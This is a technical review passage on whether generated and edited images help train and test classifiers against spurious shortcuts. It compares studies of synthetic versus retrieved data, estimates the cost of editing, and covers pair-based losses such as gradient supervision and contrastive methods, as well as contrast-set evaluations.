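Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures generated by the model are more useful for training than real pictures from the same collection. They retrieved real pictures by searching the captions for class names or by using CLIP to find pictures similar to a description. They then fine-tuned CLIP on either generated or retrieved pictures, in equal numbers, and trained a new output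 layer on the task's own data.

Accuracy at naming the aircraft model rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures, and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved pictures. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Generated pictures helped more on aircraft than on the other four tasks, but retrieved pictures did as well or better on all five. Adding generated aircraft pictures to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

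One reason is that the generator got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones did not. An edit can avoid such errors by leaving the aircraft unchanged.

In an experiment closer to editing, Geng and colleagues also added noise to the retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which redraws the details but keeps much of the composition. On aircraft, even a little redrawing made the pictures less useful than the untouched ones. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall much until the noise reached about half strength. At that strength, the redrawn pictures were still more useful than pictures generated from scratch on both tasks.

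Keeping a source picture therefore recovers some of what fresh generation loses, but passing it through the generator still does some harm, especially when classes differ in small details. Geng and colleagues did not change any factor on purpose, so their experiment measured the harm from editing without its intended benefit. They also used standard test sets and left robustness for later work. They suggest that generated pictures might be more useful if they showed combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's training data. Edits that break a shortcut often produce such combinations.

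Earlier studies found similar results. When researchers trained networks from scratch on small parts of ImageNet, retrieved pictures helped more than generated ones, but on the full dataset the two helped about equally. For medical images, however, a generator adapted to real medical images produced better training data than retrieval from LAION, perhaps because LAION, a general web collection, contains few suitable scans.

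Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated how many fresh pictures replace a real one. For 100 ImageNet classes, with Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator and ResNet-50 as the classifier, they fitted

g/n = 1.51^(n/13,000) × (1.68^(r/n) − 1)

Here n is the number of original pictures, r is the number of real pictures added, and g is the number of generated pictures that would raise accuracy by the same amount. The table shows g/r, calculated with this formula and two similar ones, when the added real pictures double the training set.

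| Generator and classifier | 6,500 originals | 26,000 originals |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ViT-B/32 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Generator trained only on the originals, ResNet-50 | 36 | 33 |

An image from Stable Diffusion 3 helped roughly as much as a real one when the training set was small, but less when it was larger. A generator trained only on the original images was of little use because it added no outside information and produced many distorted objects.

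These exchange rates are rough. Wang and colleagues write that it always takes more generated pictures than real ones when the generator is trained only on the originals, but their formula for blood cells gives a rate of about 0.6 with 6,000 originals. Their tests also use pictures of the same kind as the training data, so a real picture of the usual scene helps on the test but may do nothing to weaken a shortcut.

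### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Image editors have improved since Stable Diffusion 1.5. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) tests newer models such as GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), researchers used generative editors and rule-based programs to change the conditions in 40 clear-day photographs. The generative editors' results were much more realistic, with some exceptions. More realistic edits should have fewer artefacts, but this is not evidence that they make better training data than photographs.

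Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared edited images directly with new ones. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They chose the training X-rays so that the patient's sex predicted the disease, then added one generated X-ray for each original, with the link between sex and disease reversed. They trained the generator on the original, biased X-rays.

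The table shows AUC, the probability (in percent) that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50. These results are for the version of the method that also adjusts features the disease affects, such as lung volume.

| Share of data labelled | Sex matches disease in | Nothing added | Fresh pictures | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of cases | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
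| 100% | 95% of cases | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| 1% | 50% of cases | 78.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| 1% | 95% of cases | 72.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

Edited images helped more than new ones when sex predicted the disease and all the labels were available, but new images helped more when labels were few. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that an edit can only vary an existing labelled image, so edits of a few images have little variety. Huang and colleagues found the same limitation in text, where edits added less new wording than new examples did.

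The rows where sex matches the disease in half of the cases are a control, because they have no shortcut to remove. With 1% of the labels, edits raised AUC by 5.4 points without a shortcut and 1.9 points with a strong one, so much of the benefit in small datasets may come from having more pictures. With all the labels, the gains were 0.2 points without a shortcut and 2.5 points with a strong one, so there the edits seem to have weakened the shortcut.

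When sex matched the disease in every training case, edited images raised AUC only from 50.3 to 52.7. The generator's training data had no examples that broke this match, and the generator apparently could not separate the two factors. An editor for such a dataset needs information from outside that dataset.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained classifiers with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC, a separate collection of real X-rays. AUC was 87.3 with no added images, 89.2 with newly generated images and 89.7 with edited ones. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond the generator's own images, but it doesn't show whether the same number of extra real X-rays would have helped more.

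Rahat (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI*, kept the real subject of each picture and generated only a new background. Compared with baseline models, accuracy improved by 15.6% on familiar data and 23.5% on out-of-distribution data. Rahat also tested on images that the editing program had not made, including 511 sketches and 102 pictures from ImageNet-V2, a newer ImageNet test set. Each of those 102 pictures accounts for about one percentage point of accuracy on that test.

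A comparison can be unfair even when each data source supplies the same number of examples. *CF-VLM* (2025) compared several sources of training data, using 10,000 image–text pairs from each. One source was photographs edited in Photoshop, with captions that two people had checked. The researchers had only 2,000 such pairs and resampled them to reach 10,000, so the most carefully made source had at most a fifth as many distinct examples.

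### The cost of a usable edited image

The price of an edited image depends on how many attempts fail and who checks them. If a filter and then a person check each edit, the cost of a usable one is

(g/p + h)/a + F/N

where g is the cost of generating an edit, p is the share that passes the automatic filter, h is the cost of a human check, and a is the share of checked edits that the person accepts. F is the cost of finding out which factor to edit, spread over N usable edits.

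Generating edited images is cheap. Dunlap and colleagues took 7 hours to make two edits of each iWildCam picture, or about 2 seconds an edit. Even if that took ten graphics cards, at an assumed $1 an hour each, an edit cost about 0.6 cents. SCE, a slower method, took 50 seconds an edit when Bender and Morik measured it on an A100, a more powerful card. At $2 an hour, that would cost about 3 cents an edit.

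Filters raise this cost by discarding pictures. Wang and colleagues discarded the bottom 20% of their Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, while Geng and colleagues kept only the top 30%. Keeping 30% raises the generation cost per kept picture from 0.6 to about 2 cents, which is still much less than the cost of a person's time.

A person must check whether each edited image's label is still correct and whether anything else changed. Bender and colleagues describe human checking as impractical when it requires feedback on thousands of images. Automatic checking was not reliable in 2025. In *EditInspector* (2025), the best model compared, GPT-4o, scored only 65.7% at detecting artefacts in edited images. Current models are probably better, but someone still has to measure their errors on the task at hand.

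Checking types of edit instead of individual pictures saves much more work. Bender and Morik calculate that checking K edits along each of N directions for M classifiers takes N × M × K decisions, while checking each direction once takes N. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 200 edits per direction, the number of decisions falls from 6,000 to 10. But individual failures stay in the training set, which matters most for edits meant to change the label.

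### A worked case

Suppose a researcher wants 2,000 edited pictures of waterbirds on land. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- Generation costs 2 cents for each picture that passes the filter.
- A person answers two questions about each picture at 15 cents each, the price Kaushik and colleagues paid for a text check.
- Finding the shortcut takes one eight-hour day at $30 an hour, which adds 12 cents to each usable edit.
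- Labelling an ordinary picture costs 15 cents, and unlabelled pictures are free.

The share of usable edits is the most uncertain figure. In Alavi's tests, between 14% and 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background as intended. The table uses both figures and adds 90% for a much better editor.

It then divides the cost of an edit by three prices for a photograph. Any labelled bird picture costs 15 cents. If waterbirds on land are as rare as in the Waterbirds training set (56 in 4,795), finding one by labelling pictures at random costs $12.84. If one in ten results from a text search is suitable, finding one costs $1.50.

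| Usable share | Cost of an edit | Ratio to any photograph | Ratio to a rare one found by search | Ratio to a rare one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $2.41 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 43% | $0.86 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 90% | $0.48 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

If 43% of edits are usable, an edit would have to be worth almost six ordinary bird photographs to justify its share of the budget. Compared with finding photographs of the rare scene at random, an edit would only have to be worth more than a fifteenth of one such photograph.

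Whether it is worth that much is uncertain. At Geng and colleagues' rate of 33 generated aircraft images to one real image, editing would not be worthwhile even then. At Wang and colleagues' highest rate for Stable Diffusion 3, 2.5 to one, editing would easily beat random search but not text search, which it would match only at 1.7 to one. Both rates are for images generated from scratch, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for edits that break a shortcut.

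The human checks account for most of the cost. If the researcher checks only the type of edit, the cost falls to about 14 cents a picture, slightly less than the price of labelling an ordinary one. But if only 43% of those pictures are usable, each usable one would cost about 33 cents.

### Rare scenes and pretrained models

Editing helps most when a scene is rare in photographs but easy for an image generator to produce. Cows on beaches are a good example, since a generator's training data includes plenty of both cows and beaches. A larger sample of ordinary cow pictures would mostly add more cows in meadows. Adding 2,000 photographs to the baseline therefore matches the number of edited images but adds fewer cows in unusual settings.

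Search weakens this argument, because a large enough collection probably contains some cows on beaches. But Geng and colleagues' caption search of LAION-2B left only 139,000 aircraft pictures after filtering, and a combination of two unusual features will be much rarer. There may also be no large collection to search for private or specialised images, such as hospital scans.

A pretrained classifier may already recognise the rare scene, which makes both edits and photographs of it less useful. In text, edits no longer helped on MultiNLI once researchers used RoBERTa. Similarly, Bender and colleagues' classifier of railway cars used DINOv3, a strongly pretrained image model, and was already so accurate that even a perfect set of edits could have added no more than 3.6 points.

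Pretraining does not always keep a classifier from learning a spurious correlation, though. Bender and Morik's blond-hair classifier was built on CLIP, yet edited images improved it by 17 points. Gender agreed with hair colour in 98% of its training pictures. Useful knowledge in the pretrained model does not help much if the output layer can do well by relying on gender.

A model can see a picture in pretraining without learning from it. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model that had been pretrained on LAION-2B, and pictures retrieved from that same collection still raised its accuracy on aircraft by almost 18 points. So it is better to measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut than to guess from its pretraining. Fifty photographs of the rare scene would cost $75, at $1.50 each, and would be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 96%.

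The evidence on small training sets is also mixed. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD's gains were especially large when data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. In Ibrahim and colleagues' X-ray tests, however, new images worked better than edited ones when labels were scarce. Both results could hold if edits help most when the original images are few but varied enough to edit.

### A fair test for images

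In the worked case, 2,000 edits at a usable share of 43% cost about $1,730. A convincing study would train the same classifier on each of these sets:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | shows the total gain from adding anything |
| Seeds and 2,000 edits | tests the method |
| Seeds and 2,000 random photographs | matches the number of pictures |
| Seeds and about 11,500 random photographs | matches the cost, at 15 cents each |
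| Seeds and about 1,150 photographs of the rare scene | matches the cost when a search is possible, at $1.50 each |
| Seeds and 2,000 pictures redrawn without an intended change | separates the effect of the generator from the effect of the edit |

At the Waterbirds rate, the 11,500 random photographs would include about 135 waterbirds on land. The researchers should weight rare pictures more heavily in this baseline, for example with Group DRO, because the edits also rebalance the data. They should also tune every classifier with equal care, because a poorly trained baseline can exaggerate the benefit of edits, as the BERT results on film reviews showed.

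The researchers should choose the factor and make the edits without drawing on the test pictures, unlike ALIA, whose settings for iWildCam did draw on them. They should repeat the comparison with a small and a large seed set, and with a classifier trained from scratch and a strongly pretrained one, to see whether edits help less as data and pretraining increase.

The test pictures should be natural photographs from new places, including real examples of the rare scene. If the same program edits the training and test pictures, a classifier can raise its test score by learning that program's artefacts. Detecting a difference of 2 points at an accuracy of about 75% takes roughly 3,750 test pictures if the two scores are treated as independent, and comparing worst-group accuracy takes that many in each group. At $1.50 a picture, 3,750 photographs of the rare scene would cost about $5,600, more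 than three times as much as the edits.

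## Using pairs as a training signal and as a test

Anyone who collects edited examples knows which original each one came from. Plain augmentation discards this pairing, because training programs shuffle the examples and compute an error for each one separately. Some researchers use the pairing as an additional training signal for a classifier, and others use it to build stricter tests.

### Gradient supervision

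Teney and colleagues use each pair to train a network through gradient supervision. The network receives a text or picture as a list of numbers. Subtracting the negative example's list from the positive example's gives a direction in which the network's score should rise. The network's gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest. Gradient supervision trains the network to bring the gradient into line with the direction given by the pair.

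For a pair in which xᵢ is the negative example and xⱼ the positive one, let g be the gradient of the network's output at xᵢ, and let ĝ = xⱼ − xᵢ. The additional loss is

L_GS = 1 − (g · ĝ) / (|g| |ĝ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is 0 when they agree, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Training then minimises

L = L_main + λ L_GS

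where L_main is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the new term. The method adds two backward passes through the network for each batch of examples.

Suppose each number in x counts one word. If a review and its edited copy contain "horror" equally often, ĝ is zero for that word, so the loss penalises sensitivity to it. Unlike plain augmentation, the loss also penalises a network that can tell edited text from originals and uses "horror" as evidence for opposite labels in the two.

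The loss also discourages the network from using robust features that the editor left unchanged, since ĝ is zero for those too. In Joshi and He's linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and with unlimited data, training on originals and incomplete edits already gives weights that point exactly along the edit. Gradient supervision would therefore change nothing in that setting. Any benefit must come from limited data, nonlinear networks, or variety in what different editors change.

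### Results on text

Teney and colleagues tested the method on the human-edited film reviews and SNLI pairs. Their classifiers were small networks that average word representations and ignore word order. The table shows percent accuracy on new domains. For the last row, they applied the loss to random pairs instead of pairs made of an original and its edit.

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
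|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits, shuffled | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| With random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

On reviews, shuffled edits helped, and gradient supervision added another 0.8 to 2.3 points. Teney and colleagues also found that gradient supervision did better than a size-matched baseline for sentiment.

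On MultiNLI, shuffling the edited texts into the training set lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, although it made the set five times as large. Teney and colleagues suggest that the edited sentences are unnatural and lack the easy cues that the classifier had used. Gradient supervision raised accuracy by 4.4 points, to 0.8 points above training on the originals alone. But gradient supervision with random pairs gave 3.3 of those 4.4 points, so at most about a quarter of the improvement came from knowing which texts belonged together. The rest may come from constraining the network's gradient in general.

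Random pairs ruined the sentiment classifier, and Teney and colleagues take this as confirmation that the true pairs matter. But the weight λ was 20 for sentiment, compared with 0.01 for NLI, and at 20 the wrong directions from random pairs easily overwhelm the ordinary loss. A fairer control would have tuned λ again for the random pairs.

### Results on images

For pictures, Teney and colleagues trained a network to list which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Some objects nearly always appear together, so a network may apply the label "person" to any picture with a surfboard. The edited copies came from an earlier project, in which a program had erased one object and filled the gap. Erasing the surfer changes the label "person" from present to absent and leaves the surfboard.

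The table gives mean average precision, a score that rises when the network ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. The last column covers edited pictures whose object combinations never occur in the training set.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Originals and edits, shuffled | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
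| With gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Here random pairs did no better than shuffling, so the extra gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points seems to come from the pairing. This gain is small compared with the 5.9 points that shuffled edits added on edited pictures. That larger gain may be partly due to editing artefacts, because the same program made the training and test edits.

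The results were weaker for answering questions about pictures. Teney and colleagues made an edited copy of each picture by hiding the regions that people look at when answering the question, and marked every answer to the copy as wrong. They tested on VQA-CP, a dataset whose test questions break the training set's link between a question's first words and its answer. Gradient supervision raised overall accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%, but the gain came from yes/no questions. The researchers warn that random answers can score about 62% on those questions.

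Questions with other kinds of answer are a more reliable guide, and on these the pairing gave neither model any benefit over shuffled edits. A strong model's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.0% with shuffled edits and to 45.9% with gradient supervision. A weaker model's accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.0% with shuffled edits and to 44.7% with gradient supervision.

### Trying to keep the unedited features

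Later text methods aim to stop the classifier from concentrating on the edited words. *PairCFR* puts each original and its edits in the same batch and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the network's representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ)) ]

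where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, n runs over the texts in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The method averages this over every p and combines it with the ordinary loss.

The sum includes the edited copy of i, and only the edited features can separate the two. The other texts differ from i in many ways, so the model can push them away from i using features that the editor didn't change. A larger batch adds more of these texts, which reduces the edited copy's influence.

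*PairCFR* beat every method it was compared with, including gradient supervision, on three of four new-domain tests in each task, with four pretrained models. The comparison includes size-matched baselines, two of which train on ordinary texts with a contrastive loss. For sentiment with T5, one of these contrastive baselines beat ordinary training on the human edits, so changing the loss can help more than adding edits.

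Fan and colleagues use two other constraints. One treats the originals and the edits as separate environments and penalises a classifier if rescaling its outputs would reduce its error in either. If a classifier relies on "horror", larger outputs would reduce its error on the originals, where the shortcut works, and smaller ones would reduce its error on the edits, where the shortcut fails. The other constraint splits each text's representation into a part that affects the predicted label and a remainder, then penalises differences between the remainders of a pair.

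The table compares shuffled training with these constraints on the same human-edited data. The sentiment figures are average accuracy on SST-2, Amazon and Yelp.

| Model | Sentiment, shuffled | Sentiment, constrained | MultiNLI, shuffled | MultiNLI, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 | 90.1 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.6 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

RoBERTa gained most on SST-2, where accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.6%. Many of the errors on that dataset involved sentence structure. For example, one positive excerpt calls a film "predictable" but then praises its style. The classifier trained on shuffled edits labelled it negative, while the constrained classifier and one trained only on originals labelled it positive. Minimal edits mostly change words, so a classifier trained on them may fail to account for a "but" that reverses the sentiment.

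Fan and colleagues also report that edits generally did better than the same amount of original data, even before they added the constraints. Other teams' results make this less certain for NLI. The constrained RoBERTa scored 72.7%, which is above the 70.8% that *PairCFR* reports for ordinary data but below Joshi and He's 73.8%.

Bae and colleagues train on groups of three. The original is the anchor. A language model writes a label-flipping edit, and a program makes a label-preserving copy by blanking out words of kinds that matter little to the label, such as articles. The loss requires the anchor to be closer to the label-preserving copy than to the flipped one, by a fixed margin. Their method, SALAD, gave these average accuracies with RoBERTa-large:

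| Training | Four new sentiment sources | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Originals and randomly altered copies | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Originals and human edits | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| Originals and language-model edits | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| SALAD | 92.2 | 74.5 |

Simply adding either kind of edit to the training data lowered accuracy on MNLI-hard. SALAD turned a loss of almost 5 points into a gain of 0.9. On sentiment, copies of existing reviews with random word changes and unchanged labels beat both kinds of edit, even though they cost nothing to write.

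No baseline in this comparison received additional ordinary examples. SALAD also adds the label-preserving copies and the new loss together, so readers cannot separate their effects from these results. SALAD still reached 91.5% accuracy on sentiment and 73.8% on MNLI-hard when random word changes produced those copies instead.

The linear model suggests a limit to all these methods. If every editor changes the same features, an unedited robust feature behaves just like a spurious one. Both agree with the label in the originals, keep their values in the edits, and so disagree with the new label. No loss computed from these texts and labels alone can distinguish them. Varied edits supply the missing information, since some editor will eventually change each robust feature. Pretraining may also supply some of it.

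### Contrastive training with pictures

Label-preserving edits suit a loss that pulls the representations of a pair together. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) applies this to medical images. It builds on SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered views of each picture in a batch of N and trains a network to find each view's match among the other 2N − 1. CF-SimCLR first generates a version of the picture as it would look if it came from another domain, then uses that version to form the matching pair. This encourages the network to ignore differences between the domains.

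Training a network to treat two versions of an image alike depends on the generator changing only the intended feature. If the generator also erased a faint sign of disease, the network would learn to ignore that sign.

Le and colleagues trained CLIP on their edited pictures and captions with its usual contrastive loss, which matches each picture to its caption and separates it from the other captions in the batch. When an original and its edit are in the same batch, this loss trains CLIP to distinguish two scenes that differ in one object.

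In one of the few size-matched comparisons for images, one model trained on 13,928 real image-caption pairs from COCO and another trained on the same number of pairs, half of them generated. Both averaged 89.1% at matching pictures and captions in a new collection. Across six object-recognition datasets, the model trained on the half-generated set averaged 79.5% and the model trained on real pairs averaged 78.9%. About three quarters of that difference came from CIFAR-100, where the half-generated set raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

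### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edited pairs only for testing. Experts, often the dataset's creators, made small changes to test examples, usually altering the correct answer. The edits of one example form a contrast set. Under the strictest measure, called consistency, a model gets credit only if it answers the original and all of its edits correctly.

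Consistency reveals shortcuts that accuracy can miss. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies only on genre, and an expert reverses a review's verdict but keeps its genre. The classifier gives both versions the same label, so its accuracy over the pair is 50% but its consistency is zero, compared with an expected consistency of 25% for random guessing.

The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the state of the art at the time. The table shows results for six of the datasets, using F1 for DROP and accuracy for the rest.

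| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | questions that need arithmetic or counting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
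| UD English | which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency figures are hard to compare across datasets because the groups differ in size. NLVR2 has about two edits per original. If errors were independent, a model with the accuracies in the table would answer every example correctly in about 27% of groups, close to the 30% that Gardner and colleagues measured.

Models might score lower on the edited examples because those examples are harder. To check this, the researchers answered examples from four datasets themselves, with nobody answering examples they had written. Human accuracy on IMDb was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so difficulty does not explain BERT's drop of almost 10 points. It may explain part of the drop on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, where human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1.

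Most edits took 1 to 3 minutes each, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. Edits for the parsing task took about 15 minutes each because their annotation is more complicated. At $30 an hour, the 488 film-review edits would cost about $240 to $730. A test needs only enough examples to measure accuracy, so its cost does not grow with the training set.

Expert edits also seem harder than crowd workers' edits. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on the crowd's edits after training on 19,000 ordinary reviews. Gardner and colleagues' BERT did about as well on originals but scored 84.2% on the experts' edits. Each set has 488 edits, so chance could explain some of the difference.

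### Narrow tests and what a pass means

Incomplete edits harm training because the classifier learns to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged. They don't cause this problem in testing, because a test doesn't alter the classifier. If a classifier fails a test on negation, that result holds even if no one tested it on numbers.

Narrow edits can even be an advantage because they show why a model failed. The parsing edits cover a single ambiguity, which is whether the last phrase describes the noun or the verb. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A consistency of 17.3% is worse than guessing between the two readings, so the parser was mostly choosing one reading based on the words before the phrase. The same kind of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test, where such cases are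 too rare to affect the score much.

Huang and colleagues, despite their negative results on training, also recommend edited test sets, particularly when experts aim the edits at specific phenomena.

Passing a contrast set is much weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, since nobody can write every edit around an example. A model may pass every negation edit and still rely on a shortcut that none of the edits changed. Label-flipping edits also keep the context the same, so they do not directly test whether a new background or genre would change the answer.

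A model can also pass the test by learning how the editors write. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise against training on edits made in the same way as the test edits. Training on crowd-edited questions, for example, improved the BoolQ classifier on other crowd edits but not on the experts' edits. Gardner and colleagues also advise against letting editors see a model's answers as they work, because this would tailor the test to that model's quirks.

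### Image tests made of edited pairs

One of the original contrast sets, the one for NLVR2, already includes pictures. Experts either reworded the sentence or replaced one of the two photographs with another from a web search. A replacement photograph has no editing artefacts, but it differs from the original in much more than one factor.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the editing. One program writes a caption for a test picture, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background or an accompanying object, without changing the class name. Stable Diffusion then redraws the picture to match the new caption. These edits preserve the label, so a robust classifier's prediction should not change. When one edit replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, the classifier no longer recognised the sled.

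The researchers used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to lean on context. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Redrawn without a change | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word of the caption changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

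Redrawing a picture without changing it barely lowered scores, so the generator alone does not explain the losses of 4 to 8 points. Random changes are a stricter control, because they altered the pictures' overall statistics nearly as much as the LANCE edits did. The LANCE edits lowered scores by 2 to 5 points more than the random changes.

Wrong labels may explain much of the rest. When 15 people checked 50 of the edited pictures, they judged the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% no longer show the object, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would lose about 4 points of accuracy from the wrong labels alone.

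Label errors matter even more when a model gets credit only if it gets a whole group right. If each group has three edited pictures, and each picture independently has a 5% chance of being mislabeled, only 86% of the groups would be free of errors, and even a perfect model could score little more than 86%. In Le and colleagues' set, annotators often did not match a picture to its intended caption. If those errors are independent, both pictures are right in only about 53% of pairs.

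Le and colleagues used their pairs to test how well models find the right caption for a picture. Flava, a 2022 model, ranked the right caption first 57% less often than it did on ordinary COCO photographs. It still did so 47% less often after the researchers removed the pictures that annotators had not matched correctly. In the reverse task, finding the picture for a caption, removing those pictures shrank the drop from 16% to 3%, so most of it may have come from bad pictures.

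The caption task is also uneven because each COCO photograph has about 3.5 captions in this comparison, and presumably any of them counts as correct, while each generated picture has only one. Asking a model to choose between a caption and its edited version would avoid this problem. Le and colleagues compared the scores of the two captions for three models, including CLIP, and all three preferred the wrong caption in many pairs.

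These scores all come from models released by 2023, so they are a poor guide to current ones. But Qwen3-VL's 2026 results on Waterbirds show that the weakness still exists.
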